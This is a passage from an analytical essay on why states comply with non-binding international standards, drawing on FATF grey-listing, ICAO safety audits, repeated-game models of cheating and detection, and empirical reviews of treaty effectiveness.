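The FATF cannot fine a country or close its banks. In its statement of June 2026, the FATF (2026) even said that it does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Grey-listed countries have nonetheless reported higher costs for many years. The harm builds up in four steps:

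1. Other governments attach legal consequences to the list. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the Commission's mandate to identify high-risk countries outside the EU. Its list has largely followed the FATF's, and European banks must apply enhanced due diligence to business with the countries on it.
2. Banks do more checks and pass on the cost. A bank that cannot operate abroad itself holds accounts with foreign banks, called correspondent accounts, to make payments there. Suppose that an American bank earns $50,000 a year from such an account for a small bank in a listed country, and that the extra checks cost $80,000. It will raise its fees or close the account, even if it believes the small bank is honest.
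3. Investors react to the cost and the uncertainty. Payments take longer, loans become more expensive, and some investors choose a country where they have fewer questions to answer.
4. Local banks and exporters complain to their government, which now has a reason to pass reforms that few voters had asked for.

The role of national law in this process varies. In the United States, the Treasury tells banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their procedures, which leaves them some discretion. British law used to require enhanced due diligence for countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026, that requirement has applied automatically only to countries on the black list, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains. Firms must still do extra checks wherever they find a high risk.

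The British change could help to answer the old question of whether banks react to the information in the list or to the legal duty attached to it. If British banks now treat customers in Kenya or Vietnam much as they did before, they were probably reacting to the information. If they relax their checks, the legal duty was a major reason for those checks, and the "market pressure" was partly regulation by other governments.

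### Monaco from evaluation to removal

Monaco has fewer than 40,000 residents but a large private banking industry, so its reputation with foreign banks matters a great deal. In December 2022 MONEYVAL, the regional body for much of Europe, adopted a critical evaluation of Monaco. Monaco had time to improve and passed a series of new laws, but the FATF did not consider this enough and put it on the grey list in June 2024. A year later the European Commission decided to add Monaco to the EU's own list.

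Most of the action plan required results that Monaco could not achieve just by passing laws. It had to ask foreign authorities more often to find and seize criminal assets, punish firms that broke the rules, and provide enough staff for its financial intelligence unit, which analyses suspicious transactions. It also had to provide more judges and prosecutors, impose tougher sentences for money laundering and seize more property.

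In June 2026 the FATF provisionally decided that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. The country still had to pass an on-site assessment, according to Tanti's *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). Assessors use this visit to confirm that the reforms have begun to work and that the government intends to maintain them. Monaco was still waiting for the final decision in mid-October, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). It left the list on 30 October, after 28 months.

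The other three countries that left the list that day were Ivory Coast, after two years, Bulgaria, after three, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after four. *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List* (The Rio Times, 2026) focuses on what the decision meant for investors. Leaving the FATF's list does not end every consequence at once, because the EU has to amend its own list separately.

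Monaco's record fits the idea that listing works, but the government began its reforms before the FATF listed it. The threat of listing and the evaluators' advice may each have mattered as much as the listing itself, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

### The effect on capital flows

Listed countries often have other problems that also deter investors, such as corruption, war or a weak economy, so researchers cannot simply compare them with unlisted countries.

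Kida and Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine-learning method that chooses, from a large set of economic and political variables, the ones that best account for differences between countries. With these held constant, capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. For an economy of $50 billion, that would be $3.8 billion. The paper also estimates the effect on each type of inflow:

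| Type of inflow | Estimated fall, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0 per cent |
| Portfolio investment, such as shares and bonds | 2.9 per cent |
| Other investment, mainly bank loans and deposits | 3.6 per cent |
| All capital inflows | 7.6 per cent |

The three types add up to more than the total because the authors estimated each figure separately.

This is a very large effect for a list that doesn't call on anyone to stop investing, and its exact size is uncertain. The method can adjust only for factors recorded in the data. If a government was also losing investors' trust for some unrecorded reason, the estimate would wrongly include that loss in the list's effect. Some of the lost money may also have been criminal, in which case the fall would partly be a success.

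Other studies find smaller effects or none. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. After a listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by 7 to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not clearly change. We would expect roughly this pattern if foreign banks became more cautious. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows*, found no general effect on international bank flows.

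The studies cover different periods, lists and kinds of money, so their results do not directly contradict one another. Together they make it likely that listing hurts many countries financially, but the IMF figure is too uncertain to forecast the effect on the next country listed.

### The effect on laws

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), political scientist Julia Morse examined whether this pressure changes legislation. Terrorist financing is a good test because many countries have little terrorism and few domestic reasons to pass a detailed law against financing it.

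Morse recorded when each country made terrorist financing a crime in the form the FATF recommends. She then used a survival model to estimate how listing changed the chance that a country would pass such a law in a given period. Under the system the FATF introduced around 2010, a country generally came up for review if it failed at least 10 of 16 especially important Recommendations, so Morse could account for how badly countries had performed before the FATF chose which ones to list.

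She found that listed countries were significantly more likely to pass the law. International banks also moved resources away from listed countries, which supports her explanation that markets enforce the standard. If she is right, listing works when markets trust the assessor and the country competes for foreign capital. Iran and North Korea, which are largely cut off from international finance, have much less to lose from being listed.

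The timing of some reforms also suggests that threats work. Turkey has been an FATF member since 1991 but for years had no adequate law against terrorist financing. In October 2012 the FATF announced that it would suspend Turkey's membership on 22 February 2013 unless it acted. Turkey's parliament passed the law on 7 February. The FATF moved Thailand to a more serious category in 2012. Thailand passed new laws early in 2013 and left the list that June.

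Morse's study is the best evidence that a list without legal force can change national law in many countries. However, it measures only changes in the law and does not show whether terrorists found it harder to raise money.

### Compliance on paper

A government that wants to get off a list has an incentive to satisfy the reviewers with the least effort. Passing a law is often easier than training prosecutors or taking on powerful banks. Critics have long suspected that much of the world's compliance with the FATF standards exists only on paper.

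*Global Shell Games* (2014) describes a field experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow the FATF standards. Under those standards, the firms should identify a company's real owner, because criminals use untraceable shell companies to hide money. The researchers posed as international consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace.

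The researchers varied the emails at random. Some customers seemed to come from a country with little corruption, while others looked like corrupt officials or people with links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them. The researchers then checked which firms asked for proper identification.

Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity documents at all. Telling the firms about the international rules did not make them more likely to follow them. Offering a premium made them less likely to ask for certified documents. The results by type of country were the biggest surprise. The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company:

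| Location of the firm | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| Rich countries other than tax havens | 7.8 |
| Developing countries | 12.0 |
| Tax havens | 25.2 |

Firms in the United States were among the least strict. The FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of companies in 2006 and again in 2016, but the country never appeared on either list. Many tax havens, by contrast, came under heavy pressure from 2000, when the FATF began to publish an earlier blacklist of "non-cooperative" countries.

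The experiment shows that official standards often fail to reach the firms that should apply them. But the places under the most pressure had the strictest firms, which suggests that pressure can change practice where powerful states choose to apply it. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker because nobody assigned the pressure at random. Tax havens may also have stricter firms because they license this business, while many rich countries let almost anyone set up companies.

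### The FATF's reply: grading results

The FATF's main answer to the objection is its results ratings, introduced in 2013. The ratings soon showed a large gap between countries' laws and their results. In April 2022, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its Recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. On company ownership, about half of the countries assessed had the necessary laws, but only 9 per cent met the requirements for results.

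The referral conditions now give significant weight to results. The current round goes further by ending each evaluation with a short list of priority reforms, which members have three years to complete. If they do not, the FATF can publicly express concern. Monaco's action plan shows how much these demands differ from a request to pass another law.

The ratings still have a weakness, which Ronald Pol discusses in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018). Much of what the FATF calls an outcome is an activity, such as the number of investigations, seizures or suspicious transaction reports. A country can increase all of these without reducing crime. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors can't check whether the amount has fallen. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize well under 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through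 the financial system, probably about 0.2 per cent. That figure is rough and old, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating better ratings as proof of less laundering.

Countries can also reverse reforms after their rating improves. The US Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to report their real owners, and in March 2024 the FATF raised the American rating for company transparency to "largely compliant". A year later the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the requirement. The FATF's procedures allow but do not require members to ask a country that has significantly weakened its system to address the new problems.

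The FATF has tried to direct more of its pressure at countries with large financial sectors. When it changed its listing criteria in October 2024, the FATF (2024) said the list would better target the greatest risks to the international financial system. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a research institute, argued in its *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF should add higher standards for the financial centres that facilitate illicit flows.

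The next test will be crypto-assets. In October 2026 the FATF decided to review countries where trade in these assets is significant, and it will publish the first results in June 2027. According to 品傳媒, it has not yet named the countries or explained how it will choose them. Starting with these countries makes sense if a few of them account for most of the trade. It is unclear whether the FATF would list one of its most powerful members. No G7 country has been on a list, although South Africa and Turkey, both FATF members, have. The FATF removed South Africa from the grey list in *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025), after more than two and a half years.

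### Learning or coercion

Scholars disagree about why peer review changes policy. In *Re-thinking FATF* (2018), the political scientist Mark Nance argues that researchers have paid too much attention to coercion. He sees the FATF as a system for learning. Members agree on broad goals, try different ways of reaching them, examine one another's results and use them to revise the standard. Assessors take ideas home, and officials under review get specialist advice. In this view, the list mainly brings reluctant governments into the process.

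Jason Sharman, one of the researchers behind the shell-company experiment, gives much more weight to power. In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), he argues that blacklisting, imitation and competition for reputation with foreign investors together led many developing countries to adopt costly rules against money laundering, despite little evidence that the rules worked or that these countries needed them.

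The FATF's own procedures support both views, since they call for reviews to promote good practices and for follow-up to apply "sufficient peer pressure and accountability". If governments mainly learn from reviews, they should improve after an evaluation whether or not they face a threat. If coercion matters more, reforms should instead come shortly before deadlines and be slowest in countries that have nothing to fear.

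Turkey's law came two weeks before the country was due to be suspended, which fits the second pattern. So does the American case, in which assessors identified the problem of anonymous companies in 2006 and Congress took 15 years to act. But coercion cannot easily explain why the standards have changed, or why many countries with no prospect of being listed send experts to assess other countries and adopt ideas from them. The FATF does require members to provide assessors, but it does not plan to charge those that provide too few until the current round ends in 2031.

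The evidence suggests that learning has more influence on what governments do, while coercion has more influence on when they do it. A threat can make a parliament pass a law quickly, but investigators still have to learn how to follow money through several countries. Without a threat, learning seems to be slow where reform would hurt a strong domestic industry.

### Safety audits and airline restrictions

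Aviation has a similar system, but governments apply most of the pressure. ICAO began regular safety audits of its member states in 1999. Its auditors work through several hundred questions on topics such as pilot licensing, aircraft inspection and accident investigation, and ICAO publishes the percentage of requirements that each state meets. When auditors find an immediate risk, they issue a "significant safety concern", which ICAO makes public if the state does not resolve it in time.

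The audits look at the authority that supervises airlines, not at each airline. A country may have an excellent airline and a very weak regulator. The ICAO cannot ground anyone's aircraft, but its members control access to their own airports, and two of the largest markets use this power systematically:

| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1992 | 2006 |
| Who is judged | The foreign aviation authority, against ICAO standards | Individual airlines, or all airlines under one authority |
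| Consequence of a bad result | Existing flights may continue under closer inspection, but airlines cannot add services or carry passengers under an American airline's code | The airlines may not fly to, from or within the EU |

An ICAO audit in early 2015 found that Thailand's aviation authority had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published its safety concern in June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. The Thai government created a new regulator, which had to check the airlines again. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the top rating until April 2025.

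Larger countries also respond to market pressure. The United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, so Mexican airlines could not open new routes to their most important foreign market while American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation laws and regained the top rating in September 2023. In 2007 the EU banned every Indonesian airline. It let the first ones back two years later and lifted the last restrictions in 2018.

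These cases show that restrictions can push governments to reform, but not how many accidents the reforms prevented. Flying has become safer in most of the world for many other reasons, including better aircraft.

Aviation restrictions are more targeted than a grey listing. They affect the airlines that a weak authority supervises, while a bank's caution about a listed country can affect all its customers, including charities and families who receive money from abroad. Aviation authorities also have better information about results, because plane crashes are hard to hide, while successful money laundering usually stays secret.

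Another advantage is that states can act against a powerful country's product without waiting for an international body. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the EU did the same a day later. The United States, whose regulator had certified the aircraft and at first defended it, followed on 13 March. Each government could close its own airspace without a vote at ICAO.

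## When states keep to non-binding standards and when they do not

A government that ignores a standard may face cautious banks or closed airspace. Some standards work without such penalties because every government wants to do what the others do. Penalties are needed when each government gains by departing from the standard while the rest keep to it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, treat these as two different games.

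### Coordination problems

In a coordination problem, each state does best by matching the others. For example, the ICAO publishes a format for the lines of passport text that machines read at borders, and a government that invented its own format would mainly cause trouble for its own citizens abroad.

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose between standards X and Y. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's:

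| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B uses X, A gets 3 from using X and nothing from using Y. Once both states use the same standard, neither gains by leaving it, so nobody needs to inspect or punish anyone, and a legal duty would add very little. Each state only needs to know which standard the other will use, and a body can tell them by publishing one.

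States can still disagree about which standard to choose. Suppose that A gets 4 and B gets 2 when both use X, and the reverse when both use Y. Both still prefer any match to a mismatch, but each will hold out for its own standard. European governments failed in this way to agree on a single colour television system in the mid-1960s. France and the Soviet Union chose one, and West Germany and most of western Europe chose another. If A and B agree on X, however, the agreement is stable, because B would get 0 instead of 2 by leaving it.

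### Cooperation problems

In a cooperation problem, each state gains by cheating. Two states that fish the same stock would both be better off if both limited their catch, but each would earn most by fishing freely while the other held back:

| | B limits its catch | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its catch | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by cheating whatever B does. If B limits its catch, A gets 5 by cheating instead of 3, and if B cheats, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B. If they play only once, both cheat and get 1, although both could have had 3 by limiting their catch. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

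The two problems differ in what a government would do if it were certain that all the others would follow the standard. It would follow too in a coordination problem, but would cheat in a cooperation problem. Many standards involve both problems. Bank supervisors all gain from a common definition of capital because it lets them compare banks, but each may be tempted to require slightly less capital than its neighbours, which is one reason for the delays to Basel III.

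### How soon cheating must come to light

Governments usually deal with the same partners for years, so they have to weigh an immediate gain against what they lose when those partners respond. The discount factor, d, measures how much a government values the next round compared with the present one. If d is 0.8, a benefit of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now.

Suppose that each state limits its catch until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then fishes freely for ever. Let k be the number of rounds in which a cheat gets away with it. We can then work out when restraint pays:

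1. If both states show restraint for ever, each gets 3 in every round. The total is 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which equals 3/(1 − d).
2. A state that cheats gets 5 for k rounds and 1 in every later round. Its total is (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d).
3. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k. This means that d^k must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the other state discovers the cheating after one round, d must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes three rounds, d must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. A bigger prize makes restraint harder still. If cheating alone pays 9 instead of 5, d^k must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, so with three rounds d must be about 0.91. The table also gives the results for five rounds:

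| Payoff from cheating alone | Lowest d if k = 1 | Lowest d if k = 3 | Lowest d if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

For a government with a d of 0.7, restraint is worth 10 in total. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the other state notices after one round, but about 12.1 if it notices after three. With the same payoffs and patience, the government will therefore keep to the limit if it expects to be caught after one round, but break it if it expects to be caught after three.

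The payoff of 0 for being cheated matters when a state first decides whether to risk restraint, but it does not appear in the condition.

Violations of even a well-run treaty can go undetected for years. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. Emissions began to rise again after 2012, but scientists reported this only in 2018 and traced much of the increase to eastern China a year later. Emissions then fell quickly. The delay was partly because the parties relied on countries to report their own production, and illegal producers did not report theirs.

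Bodies differ widely in how they obtain such information. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai contrasts the nuclear non-proliferation regime, where the IAEA carries out routine and special inspections, with human rights treaties. Many human rights treaty organisations have no inspectors and depend on governments' own reports and on complaints from victims and campaigners. A body that only collects members' reports will usually leave k high where a government has something to hide.

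### What the model leaves out

The calculation shows when restraint is possible, but it does not predict that states will choose it. If each state expects the other always to cheat, its best response is to cheat too, however patient both are. States need a reason to expect restraint from each other, and an agreed text can provide one even if it is not binding.

Besides patience, the discount factor reflects the risk that a government will lose power or that the agreement will collapse for some other reason. Either risk makes the government care less about later rounds. Suppose it would value next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's but sees a 10 per cent chance that the agreement will end before then. Its d is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. This is high enough for restraint if cheating yields 5 and takes three rounds to discover, but too low if cheating yields 9.

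Punishment also hurts the state that carries it out, because it too gets 1 instead of 3 in each round. It will be tempted to forgive, and a cheat may count on that. If the punishment lasts only two rounds and the other state discovers the cheating after one round, d must be at least 0.62 instead of 0.5. Harsh punishment is risky too, because data are never perfect. If states ended cooperation for good at every suspicion, a single false alarm would destroy the agreement.

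With many states, it is also hard to punish only the one that cheated. If one of 50 countries overfishes and the rest respond by overfishing too, they hurt one another as well as the offender. Penalties that affect only the offender, such as closing a port to its ships, avoid this problem. The model also assumes that there will always be another round, which may be false if cheating gives a permanent lead, as some people fear could happen in a race to build advanced AI.

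Finally, a government's interests can differ from its country's. A government may break a trade rule because an industry will reward it before the next election, even though the country as a whole loses. In their 1996 article on compliance, Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders write their agreements with this in mind, setting penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can break the rules themselves when pressure at home becomes too great.

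Governments do not always respond when they discover a violation. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. According to research that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about.

### Verdier's limits on regulators' networks

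Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in *A New World Order* that networks of national regulators, such as the Basel Committee, could govern the world effectively without a world government. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier used the difference between the two games to challenge this popular view. He summarises his reply in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

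He starts from the fact that domestic laws, legislatures and industries limit what regulators can agree to, so they cannot simply pursue what would be best for the world. When a standard would benefit some countries more than others, regulators bargain as hard as diplomats do, but cannot offer concessions on other subjects. They therefore tend to settle such disputes by weakening the standard or accepting the version that powerful states want.

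Even after the network adopts a standard, each regulator comes under pressure to apply it loosely for the benefit of its own firms, and the network can do little to monitor or punish this. Verdier therefore expects many standards to unravel over time.

He tests the argument on three networks, which deal with banking, securities and competition law:

| Network | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
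|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | The 1988 accord raised banks' capital worldwide in the early 1990s | Banks gradually obtained looser rules from national regulators and strongly influenced Basel II |
| IOSCO | Regulators in developed markets cooperated against securities fraud | Offshore centres attracted business with weaker rules, and powerful countries resorted to coercion |
| International Competition Network | Authorities reduced delays and inconsistencies in reviewing international mergers | Members have no common authority over competition policy |

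Non-binding standards have succeeded mostly on coordination problems, where states benefit from cooperating. Two regulators who want to catch the same fraudster, for example, both gain by sharing evidence. Further invitations to cooperate will not persuade an offshore centre that earns money from secrecy, because it would lose by sharing evidence.

Three case studies cannot show how often networks fail, and the early rise in bank capital does not fit the theory perfectly, since holding more capital is costly and each country could have gained by cheating. David Zaring, a legal scholar who defends networks, builds on this point in his *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argues that networks should be compared with other international institutions, not with perfect compliance. States also ignore treaties, and large agreements such as the Law of the Sea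 Convention have many members but are slow and often inactive. He also defends coordination as an achievement in itself, since people sign most contracts because both sides expect to gain, and nobody calls those contracts failures. Specialists may even spot chances to coordinate that diplomats at a summit would miss.

Zaring concedes, though, that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work". During the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee and IOSCO did very little at first, and the G20 leaders organised the response.

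Arner and Taylor, in *The Global Financial Crisis and the Financial Stability Board*, expect soft law to improve the everyday supervision of international banks and to raise standards in many countries, but they doubt that it can settle who pays when such a bank fails. They think states would need hard law for that, perhaps with binding arbitration, and they saw no political will for it at the G20's London summit in April 2009.

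The model helps explain the difference. Supervisors meet every few months and will need each other's help again. Huge banks rarely fail, but rescuing one is very costly, so a government gains a lot by refusing to pay, and its partners may have no early chance to respond. On 28 September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue the bank Fortis together. Within a week, the Dutch government had bought the Dutch parts of the business and the joint rescue was over.

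### Inability or unwillingness

Governments also break rules by accident or because they cannot keep them. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that this is the usual reason for violations and that deliberate ones are rare. Scholars call their approach the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage rather than an offence to punish.

"On Compliance", by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, assumes that states generally tend to comply with international agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, since there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find it plausible for several reasons. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless something important has changed. States do not have to accept agreements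 that go against their interests, and years of negotiation can change what a government believes its interests are. Governments also feel a duty to obey the law.

Only part of this carries over to non-binding standards. Officials follow routines, and negotiators can learn from one another, whether or not the text behind their work is binding. But the sense of legal duty is missing until a government writes the standard into its own law.

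Chayes and Chayes trace most breaches to three causes:

- Unclear rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration imposed no quota but obtained a "voluntary" promise from Japanese producers to sell less. Whether this broke the agreement is a matter of interpretation.
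- Lack of capacity. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, a government has to change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors, money and technical knowledge.
- Time. Rules that require social or economic change take years to have an effect, so a country may look non-compliant while it is still adjusting.

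If these are the main causes, sanctions make little sense. The parties should instead clarify the rule, pay for training and equipment, and publish information on how well each country complies. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, not a perfect one.

Tolerating doubtful conduct can be risky. The 1972 treaty against anti-missile systems, for example, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers think this encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside the border, which was a clear violation.

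### High compliance with shallow rules

Downs and colleagues dispute the managerial school's conclusion that states can do without enforcement. They compare this conclusion to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may still play few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, states that cannot enforce difficult rules will choose easy ones.

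The difficulty of a rule, or its depth, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A mathematical model of two countries that cut their tariffs shows why deeper rules need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, each country charges a tariff of 100 per cent. The countries are patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. A threat to suspend the agreement for two rounds is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even a threat to suspend the agreement forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

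The exact figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, so their case also needs evidence from real agreements, many of which they find shallow. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was not building any and the Soviet Union could complete those under construction. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. But when world trade rules became more demanding in 1995, governments also strengthened enforcement. A country that lost a case under GATT could block the ruling, whereas rulings in the new WTO took effect unless all members rejected them.

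Pollution from oil tankers is the most instructive case, because the managerial school also claims it as a success. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were between three and 30 times the legal limit. Rules adopted in 1978 required tankers to keep ballast water in separate tanks so that it did not mix with oil. The equipment was expensive and reduced cargo space, but almost every owner installed it.

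Violations had become easier to detect, because an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, while nobody may ever find out who left an oil slick on the open sea. In the model, k fell from many rounds to about one. Governments could also now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day in port cost its operator about $20,000. The managerial school is right that transparency and a better-designed rule were essential, but owners also had a strong financial reason to comply.

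The theory's weak point is that nobody can measure depth directly, and Downs and colleagues admit their estimates are crude. A critic could also say that they explain away the cases that do not fit. Several arms treaties made deep cuts without formal penalties, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem because the Soviet political system later disappeared, but the 1987 treaty came four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

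The two schools disagree mainly about which cause of failure is most common, and less about what caused a given failure. The managerial account fits aviation authorities with too few inspectors well. It fits fisheries badly, because rich countries were often the main offenders and, according to Downs and colleagues, could have afforded to monitor their boats. It also fits the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution badly. The protocol's text was clear and the parties had enough time, yet countries with greater political capacity did not comply better.

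A state may break a standard because it lacks the money or staff to comply, or because breaking it is profitable. The cause matters because fines will not solve a shortage of engineers, and training will not persuade a government to give up a profitable advantage. A reasonable first step in finding the cause is to look at how countries with ample money and staff behave. If they comply and poorer ones do not, assistance will probably help. If they break the standard too, the members have a cooperation problem.

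### Would a treaty do better?

In the repeated game, a treaty's legal force matters only if it changes the payoffs, the discount factor or the time to detection. It might do so if officials or courts at home resist breaking the law. Suppose this resistance lowers the payoff from cheating alone from 5 to 4. With detection after three rounds, the lowest d that supports restraint falls from 0.79 to about 0.69. Detection after one round would lower it further, to 0.5, even without a treaty.

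Non-binding standards can fail where they conflict with members' interests. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code of practice that discourages rich countries from recruiting health workers from poor countries with severe shortages. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports on interviews about the code's effects in four high-income countries. After 11 months, and again after four years, most of the people interviewed said the code had led to no significant change in policy. Rich countries needed nurses and doctors, and the code imposed no penalty for recruiting them. Interviews cannot rule out small effects, but such consistent answers from informed people make a large effect unlikely.

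A treaty might not have worked either. Direct comparisons are rare because governments seldom use both treaties and non-binding agreements for the same task. Southern African countries have used both for conservation areas that cross their borders. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization* assessed ten of these areas, whose founding documents included treaties, memoranda of understanding and a protocol. It found no correlation between the type of document and how well the area performed. However, ten cases could reveal only a very strong relationship, and the results are anonymous, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

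### The evidence on treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, was the first broad review of statistical research on whether treaties work. The project took ten years, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty between three or more countries.

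The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to torture, so the researchers converted the results into a common statistic. They then combined the 82 better studies to compare treaties by subject and design. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's previously published plan, included comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries. This makes it less likely that the researchers searched the data until they found something striking.

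Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the findings for policymakers:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which treaties had their intended effects? | Those on trade and finance, consistently |
| Which had no measurable effect overall? | Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime matters and security |
| Which design features went with better results outside trade and finance? | Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion |
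| Which did not? | Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency |
| Did the negotiating forum matter? | Effects seemed to shrink as more countries took part |
| When did effects appear? | Mostly at signature, less at ratification, and not at entry into force |

The result on enforcement supports Downs and colleagues. The result on transparency seems to contradict the repeated game, in which faster detection makes restraint easier, but in that game the other state always responds to what it learns. Many transparency procedures only require governments to report on themselves, and nothing happens to governments that report bad news or fail to report. Tanker inspections worked because a port could detain the ship the same day.

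Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are probably not worth the effort unless they include enforcement. The evidence is not strong enough for such a broad recommendation. The 224 studies cover a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study famous treaties with good data. Trade is also easier to measure than security. Nobody can count the wars that an arms treaty prevented, so such a treaty may have had an important effect that studies cannot measure.

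The common statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, given the uncertainty in the data, not how large the effect is. A study with a huge amount of data can clearly detect a trivial effect, while a small study can miss a major one. Comparisons between policy areas may therefore partly reflect how much data researchers had.

Most importantly, states choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept. They may agree to enforcement mainly where they already value the goal or expect to comply, in which case treaties with penalties would look more successful even if the penalties did nothing. Large and small forums also deal with different subjects. Trade agreements often come from economic organisations and human rights agreements from the UN, so the effect of a forum's size is hard to separate from the effect of its subject.

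The finding that some treaties do harm needs particular care. The review links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour, but every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so there is almost no comparison group. Conversely, Chilton and Posner warn that features of the data can make a human rights treaty look effective when it is not. For instance, if more countries ratify a treaty over the decades while their conduct improves for other reasons, a simple comparison will make the treaty appear to have caused the improvement.

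The review did not compare treaties with non-binding standards, but two of its results bear on the choice between them. If effects appear at signature, before a treaty has legal force, a non-binding declaration might have some of the same effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments through shared norms. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case neither form would have caused much of the change.

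The other result concerns enforcement, which does not always require a treaty. The FATF's standards are not binding, but its lists harm countries financially, while many treaties contain no penalties. It is unclear whether the review would count the lists as enforcement. Its original plan included "naming and shaming", but the examples in the later summary are financial sanctions and expulsion. Where each state gains by cheating, a non-binding standard that lets others detect cheating quickly and impose substantial penalties is likely to influence states more than a treaty that allows neither.

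## Legitimacy: consent, voice and accountability

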